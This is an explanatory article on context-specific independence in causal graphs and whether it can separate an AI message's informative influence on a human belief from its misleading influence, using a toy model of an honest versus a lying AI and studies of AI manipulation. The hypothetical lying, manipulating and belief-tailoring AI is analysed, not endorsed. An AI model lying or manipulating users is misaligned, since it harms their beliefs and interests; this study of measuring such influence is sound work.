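# Context-specific independence and the separation of informative from misleading influence along one causal edge

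## Why can one arrow in a causal graph carry both informing and misleading?

Two variables in a probabilistic or causal model have context-specific independence if they are independent when a third variable takes one value, but may depend on each other when it takes another. In *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013) formally defined this relation for Bayesian networks, which are graphs that represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

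A message from an AI system can correct a mistaken belief or create one. A causal model will often represent both effects with a single arrow from the message to the belief, so a designer cannot delete the misleading effect from the graph without also deleting the informative one. Context-specific independence describes arrows that have an effect in some circumstances and not in others, so it might offer a way to separate the two. Research on context-specific independence and research on AI deception appear to have developed separately, and no published work seems to have tried this.

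### A causal graph with three variables

A causal graph consists of variables, which are quantities that can take different values, and arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another represents a direct causal influence, and a variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "direct" is relative to the choice of variables, since an influence that is direct in one model may run through an intermediate step in a model with more variables.

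A small example is enough to show the problem. Its graph is W → M → B, with these variables:

- W, the world state, is the fact that the message is about. Here it is the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, which the human cannot see.
- M, the message, is what the AI tells the human about W, again 0 or 1.
- B, the belief, is the value of W that the human accepts after the message.

There is no arrow from W to B, because the human has no access to the coin except through the AI.

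Getting numbers from the graph requires a structural function for each variable, which is a rule that sets the variable's value from its parents and a random term. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses Judea Pearl's standard definition of a model with such functions. The random terms are independent of one another and are the only source of chance in the model, so once their values are set, the functions determine everything else.

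The human's rule is as follows. With probability 0.8 the human adopts the message, so that B = M. Otherwise the human ignores it and guesses by tossing another fair coin. A guess agrees with the message half the time, so

P(B = M) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The numbers keep the arithmetic simple; no experiment stands behind them.

A conditional probability table gives the same behaviour without the mechanism. It has one row for each combination of the parents' values, and each row lists the probabilities of the variable's own values. For B there are two rows:

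| Message | P(B = 0) | P(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| M = 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The table contains less information than the structural function. A human who believed the message nine times in ten and its opposite the tenth time would produce the same table as the human in the example, who guesses 20% of the time. The message would always determine the first human's belief, but it makes no difference to the second human's belief when they guess. Determining when a message has influence therefore requires the function as well as the table.

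Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other rule unchanged. Pearl writes setting M to 1 as do(M = 1). In the example, P(B = 1 | do(M = 1)) is 0.9 and P(B = 1 | do(M = 0)) is 0.1. These figures match the table because M and B have no common cause that could link them in some other way. Changing the message from 0 to 1 raises the probability of believing 1 by 80 percentage points.

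Observing the message and intervening on it give different probabilities for the coin. If the AI always reports the coin correctly, anyone who observes M = 1 can be certain that W = 1. If someone forces the message to be 1, it no longer depends on the coin, and P(W = 1 | do(M = 1)) stays at 0.5. The human then has a true belief 90% of the time when the coin shows 1 and 10% of the time when it shows 0, so the same intervention, through the same arrow, informs when W = 1 and misleads when W = 0.

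### An honest AI and a lying AI in the same graph

An honest AI follows the rule M = W, and a lying AI follows M = 1 − W. Everitt and colleagues call switching between these rules a soft intervention. A soft intervention replaces a variable's structural function with another function of the same inputs, whereas an ordinary intervention replaces it with a constant. Switching the AI's rule leaves the coin, the graph and the human's rule unchanged.

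| | Honest AI | Lying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for the message | M = W | M = 1 − W |
| Human accepts the value in the message, P(B = M) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Human's belief is true, P(B = W) | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The human treats the message the same way in both runs, but 90% of the resulting beliefs are true with the honest AI and only 10% with the lying AI. The graph doesn't show this difference because it represents only which variables depend on which, not the form of the dependence.

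Measuring the strength of the dependence would not help either. The GreaterWrong post *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* compares the chain from state to sender to receiver with a noisy communication channel. The usual measure for such channels is mutual information, which is about 0.53 bits between the coin and the belief in both runs, compared with 1 bit for a perfect report. An onlooker who knew that the AI always lies could infer the coin from the human's mistaken belief and be right nine times in ten. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) similarly observes that lies need not interfere with the exchange of information if the audience fully anticipates them, but the human in the example does not.

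This matters when using independence to separate informing from misleading, because independence concerns only whether one variable varies with another, not whether that variation brings a belief closer to the truth.

### Why deleting the arrow is no remedy

The most obvious safeguard is to remove the arrow from M to B, for example by withholding the AI's messages from the human. The human then always guesses and is right half the time. This raises the share of true beliefs from 10% to 50% if the AI lies, but lowers it from 90% to 50% if the AI is honest.

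Usually nobody knows in advance whether the AI will be honest or lie. Suppose it is honest a share h of the time and lies otherwise. Keeping the arrow makes the share of true beliefs 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h, while deleting it makes the share 0.5 for any h. Deletion therefore raises accuracy only when the AI lies more than half the time.

Even then, blocking only the lies would do better, if it were possible, as long as some messages are honest. If the human guessed whenever a lie was blocked, without drawing any conclusion from the blocking, the share of true beliefs would be 0.9h + 0.5(1 − h), or 0.5 + 0.4h. For an AI that is honest three times in four, leaving the arrow in place gives 70% true beliefs, deleting it gives 50%, and blocking only the lies gives 80%.

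The difficulty extends beyond coins. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender system that chooses posts for a user. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but do not want the system to use polarising content to make the user's clicks more predictable. In Everitt and colleagues' graph, the user's opinion is a separate variable between the posts and the clicks, so the unwanted influence has its own path. Path-specific objectives, which reward an AI only for effects along chosen paths, require such a path. In W → M → B, the message affects the belief only through the arrow M → B, so there is no second path to exclude.

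### What counts as informing and what as misleading

A message's influence is informative if it moves the human's belief towards the truth about W, and misleading if it moves the belief away from that truth. Both definitions compare the actual belief with the belief the human would otherwise have had, so the result depends in part on how that alternative is defined.

To compare the message with silence, suppose that a human who received no message would rely on the same guess that the human in the example falls back on. The honest message then changes the belief only when the human adopts it and the guess would have been wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In those cases it replaces a false belief with a true one, which accounts for the whole rise from 50% to 90%. The lying AI changes the belief equally often, from true to false. In the other 60% of cases the message has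 no influence on the belief, even though the human often accepts it.

Sobel defines a message as deceptive if it leads the receiver to beliefs "further from the truth" than another message the sender could have sent would. By that standard, the lie lowers accuracy by 80 percentage points rather than 40, because it is compared with the true report. The direction of the influence is the same on either comparison, but a figure for its size means little without the baseline.

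Using a coin, which has only two values, also avoids a complication. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"* reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state or raises it for a false one. These conditions always occur together when there are two values, but one can occur without the other when there are three. If the three values are equally likely, a truthful message that rules out one false value raises the probabilities of the true value and the other false value from 1/3 to 1/2 each. That message would count as misleading under Skyrms's second condition, which seems wrong because the message only rules out a false value.

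Neither definition refers to the sender's intent. Misleading influence is therefore broader than deception, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines as deliberately causing false beliefs. For example, an AI that reports the wrong side of the coin in good faith because its sensor is faulty misleads the human without deceiving them.

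More seriously, the definitions also leave out how a belief changes. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the person can scrutinise, from manipulation, which circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason. In their account, manipulation always does a "process harm", whatever the person ends up believing. It also does an "outcome harm" if it succeeds and the change is against the person's interests. An AI that nagged the human into accepting the correct side of the coin would be manipulating them, even though its influence would count as informative under the definitions here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes nagging and guilt trips among the standard examples of manipulation. It also discusses whether a surgeon manipulates a patient by giving a 90% survival rate instead of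 a 10% fatality rate, when both figures are accurate.

Experiments also have to keep these matters separate. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the size of the change. They call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" because it can include the combined effects of fair arguments and manipulative cues. It does not separate changes toward true beliefs from changes toward false ones.

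A definition based on truth is therefore an incomplete account of harmful influence. It does have the advantage of a fixed standard, W, whereas researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Dividing the arrow by circumstances

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of causal models, an arrow from one variable to another means that intervening on the first changes the second at some setting of the other variables, though not necessarily at every setting. The entry's example is a gas grill, where the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if someone presses it, 0 if not). The gas level is a parent of the flame, yet turning up the gas produces no flame when the igniter is at 0. The graph still includes the arrow because, as Boutilier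 and colleagues explain, its structure can capture only independencies that hold for every value of the variables they are conditioned on.

The human's rule has a similar form. The message determines the belief when the human adopts the message, but has no effect when the human guesses. The arrow from M to B is therefore active in some circumstances and inactive in others. This division does not separate informing from misleading, because the honest AI informs and the lying AI misleads only when the human adopts the message.

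A useful division would need some other circumstance, one in which the message can move the belief towards the truth but not away from it. A variable in the model would have to be able to represent that circumstance and, for the division to be practical, the human or the designer would have to be able to observe it or bring it about. The literature on context-specific independence calls an assignment of values to such variables a context. (Some writers on causal models use the word more narrowly, for the values of the variables that the model takes as given from outside.) The question is whether any context can separate informing from misleading when the single arrow from M to B carries both.

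## What is context-specific independence?

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one never changes the probabilities of the other. Conditional independence requires this only of someone who already knows certain further variables. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

for all values x, y and z such that y and z can occur together. The equation must hold at every value of Z. Boutilier and colleagues, who first presented their account at a conference in 1996, relax this requirement for some of the known variables. They call these variables C and fix them at one assignment of values, c, which is the context. X and Y are contextually independent given Z and c if

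P(x | y, z, c) = P(x | z, c)

for all values x, y and z such that y, z and c can occur together. Nothing follows about other assignments to C. If the equation happens to hold at all of them, the result is ordinary conditional independence given Z and C.

Poole and Zhang (2011), in *Exploiting Contextual Independence in Probabilistic Inference*, give the example of a house with central air conditioning. When the air conditioning is on, the indoor temperature depends on the thermostat setting but not on the outdoor temperature. When it is off, the reverse is true. An ordinary graph needs arrows into the indoor temperature from both the thermostat setting and the outdoor temperature.

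### Repeated rows in a table

Context-specific independence appears in a conditional probability table as repeated rows. Boutilier and colleagues use a variable X with three parents, U, V and W, each true or false (this W has nothing to do with the coin). The three parents have eight combinations of values, so the table has eight rows:

| U | V | W | P(X = true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | p1 |
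| true | true | false | p1 |
| true | false | true | p1 |
| true | false | false | p1 |
| false | true | true | p2 |
| false | true | false | p3 |
| false | false | true | p4 |
| false | false | false | p5 |

When U is true, X has the same distribution whatever the values of V and W. Five distributions therefore suffice instead of eight.

The saving grows quickly with the number of parents. Kumar and Kuželka (2021), in *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting*, describe a fever that depends on ten diseases. Medical experts would have to estimate 1,024 probabilities to fill in the full table. If one of the diseases always causes a high fever, a single estimate covers the 512 rows in which the patient has that disease.

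An arrow is vacuous in a context if it makes no difference there. When U is true, the arrow from V to X is vacuous because changing V while holding W fixed never changes the distribution of X, whichever value W has. By the same test, the arrow from W to X is also vacuous. When U is false, neither arrow is vacuous. A context that does not fix the value of U, such as "V is true", does not make the arrow from W vacuous, because W still affects X when U is false.

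### The same table as a tree

A decision tree stores the five distributions without the repetition:

- U is true: p1
- U is false:
  - V is true:
    - W is true: p2
    - W is false: p3
  - V is false:
    - W is true: p4
    - W is false: p5

To find the distribution of X, one starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch that matches each parent's value. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the arrow from a parent to X is vacuous in a context if the parent doesn't appear on any path compatible with that context. If U is true, the only compatible path ends immediately at p1 and includes neither V nor W, so the arrows from V and W are both vacuous.

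Kumar and Kuželka write a tree of this kind as a list of if–else rules. In one of their examples, a machine breaks down with probability 0.9 if the temperature is above 30 degrees. At 30 degrees or below, the probability is 0.6 if the cooling has failed and 0.1 if it works. The cooling therefore has no effect above 30 degrees. The context here is a range of temperatures, not a single value.

The tree test never identifies a live arrow as vacuous, but it can miss vacuous arrows. Suppose p2 equals p1. Then U makes no difference when V and W are both true, so the arrow from U is vacuous in that context. The tree doesn't show this because every path begins by testing U. A tree that tested V and W first could show it, but would no longer show that V is irrelevant when U is true. The parent a tree tests first lies on every path, so the test can never find that parent's arrow vacuous. When p2 equals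 p1, each of the three arrows is vacuous in some context, so no single tree can show all three to be vacuous.

Still, Boutilier and colleagues prove that no test based only on the tree's shape can do better. If a compatible path tests a parent, some choice of probabilities at the ends of the branches makes that parent's arrow live. Detecting coincidences such as p1 = p2 requires checking the probabilities themselves.

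### Writing the contexts on the arrows

*Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Pensar, Nyman and colleagues, 2013) avoids the problem of order by putting the information on the graph itself. In a labelled directed acyclic graph, each arrow can have a label listing the combinations of values of the child's other parents at which the arrow is vacuous. ("Directed acyclic" means that no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point.) In the table above, the label on the arrow from V to X is "U true, W either". If p2 equals p1, the arrow from U gets the label "V true, W true", and the graph can have both labels at once.

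Pensar and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Dan Geiger and David Heckerman's earlier work. A guard watches people approach a secured building. Spies always wear a badge, visitors never do, and female workers wear one more often than male workers. The person's type (spy, visitor or worker) and gender both have arrows to the badge, but gender matters only for workers, so the arrow from gender gets the label "spy, visitor". The label reduces the number of probabilities in the model from 11 to 9, because spies and visitors each have one badge probability instead of two.

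Some entries in a label follow from others. Suppose that, according to the labels, W is irrelevant whenever U is true, and V is irrelevant when U and W are both true. Then V must also be irrelevant when U is true and W is false, because changing W has no effect when U is true. Pensar and colleagues call a labelled graph maximal if its labels include all such consequences. They also leave out any arrow that is vacuous in every case, because it represents no dependence.

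The labels add information to the arrows. *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (2021) shows by example that the causal graph alone does not in general determine context-specific independencies. A modeller has to know them from another source or derive them from further assumptions.

### A gate in the running example

In the graph W → M → B, the arrow from message to belief cannot have a label, because a label refers to the child's other parents and B has no parent besides M. The human's occasional guess does not count as another parent, because it belongs to the random term, which is not a variable in the graph.

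A context therefore requires another variable. Let C be 1 if the human looks the coin up and 0 if not, and let the human look it up with probability 0.3, regardless of the coin and the message. A human who looks believes what the coin shows, so B = W. A human who does not look follows the earlier rule. The graph gains two arrows, from C to B and from W to B, and the table for B becomes:

| Gate C | Coin W | Message M | P(B = 1) |
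|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The labels follow directly:

| Arrow | Vacuous when | Live when |
|---|---|---|
| M → B | C = 1, for either value of W | C = 0 |
| W → B | C = 0, for either value of M | C = 1 |

The arrow from C to B has no label because looking the coin up always makes some difference to the belief. It changes the probability of believing 1 from 0.1 or 0.9 to 0 or 1. C is a gate whose value determines whether the belief depends on the message or on the coin, just as the air conditioner's switch determines which temperature matters. Boutilier and colleagues use a similar arrangement in what they call a multiplexer, a variable that copies whichever of several inputs another variable selects.

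With the gate, the human's belief is true with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if the AI is honest and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it lies. Without the gate, these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, so the human gains far more from looking when the AI lies. However, C does not filter messages by truth, since it blocks honest and lying messages alike when it is 1 and lets both through when it is 0.

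### From single arrows to whole graphs

Labels concern a variable and its parents. To find independencies elsewhere in the graph, Boutilier and colleagues combine the labels with d-separation, the standard test for conditional independence in a graph.

The test examines every path between two variables, following arrows in either direction. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a path is active, given a set of known variables, if it meets two conditions. Wherever two arrows on the path point at the same variable, that variable or one of its descendants must be known. Every other variable between the two ends must be unknown. Otherwise, the path is blocked. If all the paths between two variables are blocked, the variables are d-separated, which means they are independent given the known variables.

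In the original chain W → M → B, knowing the message blocks the only path from coin to belief, so someone who knows what the AI said learns nothing more about the belief from seeing the coin. The condition on arrows that meet is less intuitive, but the gas grill illustrates it, since its flame needs both gas and a pressed igniter. The gas level and the igniter may be independent, but knowing whether there is a flame makes them dependent. Someone who sees no flame while the gas is on can conclude that nobody has pressed the igniter.

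CSI-separation is d-separation applied after deleting every arrow that is vacuous in the context, with the context's variables treated as known. With the gate in place, M and B have an arrow between them, so ordinary d-separation can never separate them. In the context C = 1, where the human has looked, that arrow disappears. The path M ← W → B remains, but knowing W blocks it, so the message and the belief are independent given the coin. In the context C = 0, the arrow W → B disappears instead, so the coin and the belief are independent given the message.

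When C = 1, a test of whether M and B are independent must condition on W. If the AI is honest, its message always matches the belief of a human who looks, because both match the coin. An observer who sees only the message can therefore predict the belief perfectly, although the message has no effect on it. Boutilier and colleagues' formal definition of a vacuous arrow conditions only on the context, so taken literally it would not count M → B as vacuous here. Their procedure for checking the table gives the right answer because it goes through each value of the other parents. Pensar and colleagues include that check in the definition of a label.

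Boutilier and colleagues prove two theorems about CSI-separation. Theorem 2.4 states that the procedure is sound, meaning that every independence it finds holds in every distribution that fits the graph and its local independencies. Theorem 2.5, on completeness, states that for any graph and any set of local independencies, some fitting distribution has exactly the independencies that the procedure finds. If so, no method that uses only the graph and the local independencies could find more.

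Pensar and colleagues show that the procedure is incomplete, following an observation by Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman. For example, suppose a signal from A must pass through a relay R to reach D. A switch connects A to R in one position and R to D in the other, but never makes both connections at once, so A cannot affect D. Applying CSI-separation to each position of the switch separately shows that A and D are independent. Applying it once without fixing the switch leaves the path A → R → D unbroken, because each arrow is active in one of the positions. A and D are independent in every distribution that fits the graph, so Theorem 2.5 as stated cannot hold for this graph.

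This gap does not undermine Theorem 2.4, which matters more to a designer who wants to rely on a deleted arrow. It means only that some independencies have to be found case by case, and large graphs can have too many cases to check. Kumar and Kuželka note that verifying an arbitrary context-specific independence is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast for every graph.

Deleting several arrows into the same variable requires more care. Suppose again that the AI is always honest and the human has looked. The message and the coin then always agree, and the belief equals both. Among the combinations that occur, the belief can be written as a function of the coin alone or of the message alone, so either arrow seems unnecessary. But if both were deleted, the belief would no longer track the coin. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) therefore allows the joint deletion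 of several arrows into a variable only if the variable ignores all those parents together. In the running example, the human's rule determines which arrow can be deleted, because it also specifies what the human would believe if the coin and the message disagreed.

### Independence among some values only

An arrow can be non-vacuous even though many changes along it have no effect. Suppose the AI has three messages instead of two: "the coin shows 1", "it landed on 1" and "the coin shows 0". For a human who does not look, let the probability of believing 1 be 0.9 after either of the first two messages and 0.1 after the third. Switching between the first two messages does not change this probability. The arrow from M to B is still not vacuous, because context-specific independence requires all the messages to have the same effect on B, and "the coin shows 0" has a different effect from the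 other two.

*Learning and interpreting asymmetry-labeled DAGs* (2023) calls this looser relation partial conditional independence. It adds something new only for a variable with more than two values, because a comparison needs at least two values, and with a two-valued variable those two are the whole set. It therefore adds nothing for the original M, whose values are 0 and 1.

Wong and Butz (2013), in *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define a related notion with a stricter condition. The combinations of two variables' values that can occur in a given context must divide into separate blocks, so that one variable's values in a block never occur with the other's values from outside it. The two variables are weakly independent in that context if they are independent within at least one block. In their example, a variable X takes the values 0 and 1 only when two other variables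 are also 0 or 1, and takes the value 2 only when those variables are 2 or 3. Within the block of zeros and ones, the other two variables have no effect on the probabilities of X. Across the whole table they do have an effect, because they determine whether X can be 2.

The three messages meet this condition only if the human never guesses. A human who always believes the AI will believe 1 after either wording for 1 and 0 after the remaining message, which gives two blocks. Within the first block, the choice of wording makes no difference. If the human sometimes guesses, any belief can follow any message, so all three messages fall into a single block. Within that block the message affects the belief, so weak independence fails, even though the two wordings for 1 still have identical effects.

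Grouping messages in this way shows a designer which changes of wording leave the belief unchanged. It does not separate true messages from false ones, because both wordings for 1 are informative when the coin shows 1 and misleading when it shows 0.

### Where the idea came from

Boutilier and colleagues gave context-specific independence its standard definition but were not the first to use it. Poole and Zhang trace it to 1993 work by Smith, Holtzman and Matheson on influence diagrams, which are graphs for decisions under uncertainty. *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations* (Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen, 2020) credits both Boutilier and colleagues and a 1991 paper by Solomon Shimony.

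David Heckerman's 1990 Stanford thesis, now available as *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), is earlier still and covers two kinds of independence that hold only for some values. Heckerman considers an expert who uses observations to judge among several hypotheses, such as possible diseases. Two observations may be independent of each other under one hypothesis but dependent under another, which is context-specific independence with the hypothesis as the context. An observation may also help separate a subset of the hypotheses from the rest without distinguishing among those in the subset. Heckerman represented these relations with a collection of small networks, whereas Boutilier and colleagues kept a single network and put the structure into its tables.

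They also connected the idea to causation, remarking that Judea Pearl's 1994 account of actions is an instance of context-specific independence. Tikka and colleagues make this explicit by giving each variable an extra parent that records whether someone has intervened on it. When someone has, the arrows from all its usual causes are vacuous.

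## When does context-specific independence show that a message had no influence?

"The message had no influence in this context" can mean any of three things:

- The statistical claim is that, in data from that context, beliefs do not vary with the message once the other relevant variables are known.
- The interventional claim is that setting the message from outside would leave the distribution of beliefs in that context unchanged.
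- The functional claim is that the structural function ignores the message in that context, so no individual would have believed anything different after a different message.

All three are true of the human who has looked up the coin. The rule B = W doesn't include the message, so changing the message changes nobody's belief, and the data show no dependence of belief on the message once the coin is known.

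The functional claim always implies the interventional one. It also implies the statistical one if the data include every common cause of the message and the belief. The reverse inferences, from data to interventions and from interventions to individuals, can both fail.

### A divided audience

Suppose that everyone believes the AI on ordinary topics. On politically charged topics, half the audience believes whatever the AI says and the other half believes the opposite, and which half a person belongs to has nothing to do with the message. On charged topics, then,

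P(B = 1 | do(M = 0)) = P(B = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 0.5.

For charged topics, the rows are the same for both messages, so the arrow from message to belief is vacuous in that context by the usual definition. An experimenter who assigned messages at random would find about 50% believing 1 in both groups, however many people took part, even though a different message would have changed every participant's belief.

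The informative and misleading influences cancel out here. If the message is true and people would otherwise have guessed, it corrects the trusting people who would have guessed wrong, a quarter of the audience, and misleads the contrarians who would have guessed right, another quarter. A designer who concluded from the repeated rows that the message was safe would overlook both groups.

The graph doesn't show this because a person's attitude to the AI is part of the random term. If the experimenter measures that attitude and adds it to the graph as a parent of the belief, the rows are no longer identical. After message 1, all the trusting people believe 1 and none of the contrarians do. Whether an arrow is vacuous therefore depends partly on which variables the modeller includes. Without a measure of attitude, or repeated observations of the same people, the experimenter can't distinguish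 this audience from one that ignores the AI and guesses, however much data they collect.

### An AI that never lies

The second failure comes from gaps in the data. Suppose the AI is honest, so M = W, and the human does not look the coin up and holds a belief that matches the message 90% of the time. When the coin shows 1, the AI never sends the message 0. The definition of independence covers only values that can occur together, so there is no second message to compare, and the message and the belief count as independent given W = 1. Yet lying by setting the message to 0 would lower the probability that the human believes 1 from 0.9 to 0.1.

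Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, study this as a problem of observational support, the range of values that actually occur. In their example, a quantity depends on temperature only above freezing. In winter samples the temperature never rises above freezing, so the quantity doesn't vary with it, even though the mechanism is the same as in summer.

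They therefore define more than one graph for each context. The descriptive graph includes an arrow only if the function's output varies over the values that occur in that context. The physical graph also fixes the context, but includes an arrow if the output varies over the values that occur anywhere in the data. In winter, the arrow from temperature is missing from the descriptive graph but present in the physical one. Every arrow in the descriptive graph also appears in the physical graph, and any extra arrows in the physical graph are missing from the descriptive one only because the relevant values never occur in that context.

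The same thing happens with the honest AI. In the context W = 1, the arrow from message to belief is missing from the descriptive graph. The physical graph includes it, because the AI says 0 when the coin shows 0, and the human responds. Rabel and colleagues prove that a variable's parents in the physical graph can differ between contexts only if the context variable is itself one of those parents. The coin is not a parent of the belief in W → M → B, because the human cannot see the coin. The human must therefore respond to the message 0 in the same way whichever side the coin shows, so we can infer from the truthful zeros that 90% of people would believe a false zero.

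This argument relies entirely on the missing arrow from coin to belief. If people might have glimpsed the coin, those who believed 0 after an honest 0 may have been following the coin instead of the message. If the AI never lies, the message differs from the coin only when the AI makes a mistake, so pooling the data doesn't help. To separate the two influences, someone would have to find such mistakes or set the message by hand.

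Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024) compare two systems in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*. In one, a switch multiplies the effect of a variable T by 0 or 1. In the other, the output depends on whichever is larger, T or a fixed threshold, and T almost never exceeds the threshold while the context variable is 0. In both, the output stops varying with T in that context, but only the first system switches off T's effect. In the second, T would still affect the output if it exceeded the threshold. They conclude that there is no single correct graph to learn from such data, because the right one depends on its purpose. The descriptive graph is good enough for predicting what people will believe while the AI stays honest, but not for predicting what they would believe if the AI started lying.

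### Interventions as contexts

Interventions and context-specific independence are more closely related than these examples suggest, because an intervention can itself be written as a context. Tikka and colleagues do this with the extra parent they give each variable. If I is that switch for X, with I = 1 when someone sets X from outside, then

P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X, I = 1),

so a question about an intervention becomes a question about an ordinary conditional probability in a slightly larger graph.

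A switch on the message affects only the arrows into the message, not the arrow from message to belief. A randomised experiment can therefore supply the false messages that an honest AI never sends. This settles the interventional claim but not the functional claim, as the example of the divided audience shows.

Ordinary circumstances sometimes disconnect X from a hidden common cause of X and Y. In an example from Tikka and colleagues, one value of an observed variable does this, so the effect of X can be read directly from the cases with that value. An outage that forced a personalised AI system to pick its messages at random would do the same, provided the outage affected people's beliefs only through the messages.

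### Messages chosen to suit a person's leanings

The central example in Tikka and colleagues is abstract, but it fits an AI that tailors its messages. Let L be a person's leaning towards believing 1 or 0, which researchers do not observe, with half the people leaning each way. Let A be 0 for newcomers and 1 for regular users, independent of L. The AI has no information about newcomers, so it picks their messages at random, but it usually tells regulars what they are inclined to believe. Newcomers are open to persuasion, and regulars have made up their minds. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

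| | Newcomers (A = 0) | Regulars (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 40% | 60% |
| Message | 0 or 1 at random | matches the leaning 90% of the time |
| Belief | matches the message 90% of the time | matches the leaning 90% of the time |
| P(B = 1) after message 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| P(B = 1) after message 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The figure of 0.82 comes entirely from the leaning, and the message itself has no effect. A regular who receives message 1 leans towards 1 with probability 0.9, so the probability of believing 1 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

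Among people who received message 1, a share of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.852 believe 1, compared with 0.148 of those who received message 0. A simple comparison would therefore suggest that the message moves beliefs by about 70 percentage points. The usual correction for an observed common cause, comparing within each group and then averaging, gives the same answer here. This correction fails because the leaning still links message and belief among the regulars.

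Two context-specific independencies solve the problem. Among newcomers, the arrow from leaning to message is vacuous, so the observed relation between message and belief is the causal one. Among regulars, the arrow from message to belief is vacuous, so setting the message leaves their beliefs as they are. Setting the message also doesn't change who is a newcomer and who is a regular. Combining these facts gives the formula that Tikka and colleagues derive, written here for messages and beliefs:

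P(B | do(M)) = P(B | A = 0, M) P(A = 0) + P(B | A = 1) P(A = 1).

Half the regulars believe 1, so if someone sets the message to 1, the probability of believing 1 is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If someone sets it to 0, the probability is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34. The true effect is therefore 32 percentage points, less than half the estimate from the simple comparison.

The do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from a graph, cannot produce a formula here from the graph alone. The labels supply the missing information, so the answer depends on the labels being correct. If regulars were instead persuadable, each believed the message 82% of the time, and their leanings made no difference to their beliefs, the data on user type, message and belief would be exactly the same, but the true effect would be 70 points. The conclusion that the message had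 no influence on regulars therefore rests on the researcher's prior knowledge about them, not on these data.

### How hard the general problem is

An effect is identifiable if the observed data and the assumptions determine it uniquely. Tikka and colleagues extend the do-calculus with rules for reasoning about particular contexts, and their program searches for a sequence of rules that derives a formula for the desired effect. They prove that every formula the program finds is correct. If the program finds none, a formula may still exist, because they have not proved the search complete for graphs with labels.

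Without labels, fast methods can decide whether any effect is identifiable. Tikka and colleagues show that deciding whether an effect is non-identifiable becomes NP-hard when labels are added, which means that a fast method for all such cases would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

Their simulations were correspondingly small, with 100 random graphs for each size of 7, 8 and 9 variables. They hid two variables in each graph, gave arrows labels with probability 0.5, and allowed the program 30 minutes per graph. The simulations measured the program's running time, so they don't show how often labels would help in real problems. The method also assumes that every variable has two values, that the researcher knows every label, and that every combination of values has positive probability, which rules out an AI that never lies.

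An effect can be identifiable in the graph for every context and still not be identifiable overall, even if the contexts involve only observed variables (Tikka and colleagues, Theorem 6). So splitting a problem by context, solving each part with the standard methods and adding up the answers, as in the example with newcomers and regulars, does not always work.

### Contexts without causes

Splitting by context does work when the context variables are observed and have no parents in the graph. Mokhtarian and colleagues prove this in *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables*, where they call such variables control variables. Their algorithm takes each combination of the control variables' values in turn and proceeds as follows:

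1. Delete the control variables and every arrow that is vacuous for those values.
2. Use a standard method to look for a formula for the effect in the remaining graph.
3. If there is no formula, stop and report that the effect is not identifiable.

If every combination yields a formula, the algorithm averages the results, weighting each by how often its combination occurs. The algorithm is sound and complete, so if it fails, no formula exists for the given graph and labels.

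The proof relies on the restriction to variables without parents. If a variable has no causes in the model, we learn the same about the rest of the system from observing that it has a certain value as from setting it to that value. Each context then behaves like a separate, complete causal model.

Being a regular has no causes in the example, so the algorithm applies and gives the same formula. If people's leanings affected whether they became regulars, the algorithm would no longer apply, but the formula would still be correct, because newcomers would still receive random messages and regulars would still ignore theirs. The restriction therefore excludes some problems that have an answer. If the messages turned newcomers into regulars, however, changing the messages would also change the sizes of the two groups, and the formula would be wrong.

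The algorithm stays fast as the graph grows if the number of control variables is fixed, but each additional two-valued control variable doubles the number of combinations to check. Mokhtarian and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs with 30 to 100 variables, after merging all the control variables into one. It took around 0.02 seconds for graphs with 100 variables. They report that the earlier search program sometimes needed 30 minutes for graphs with 10.

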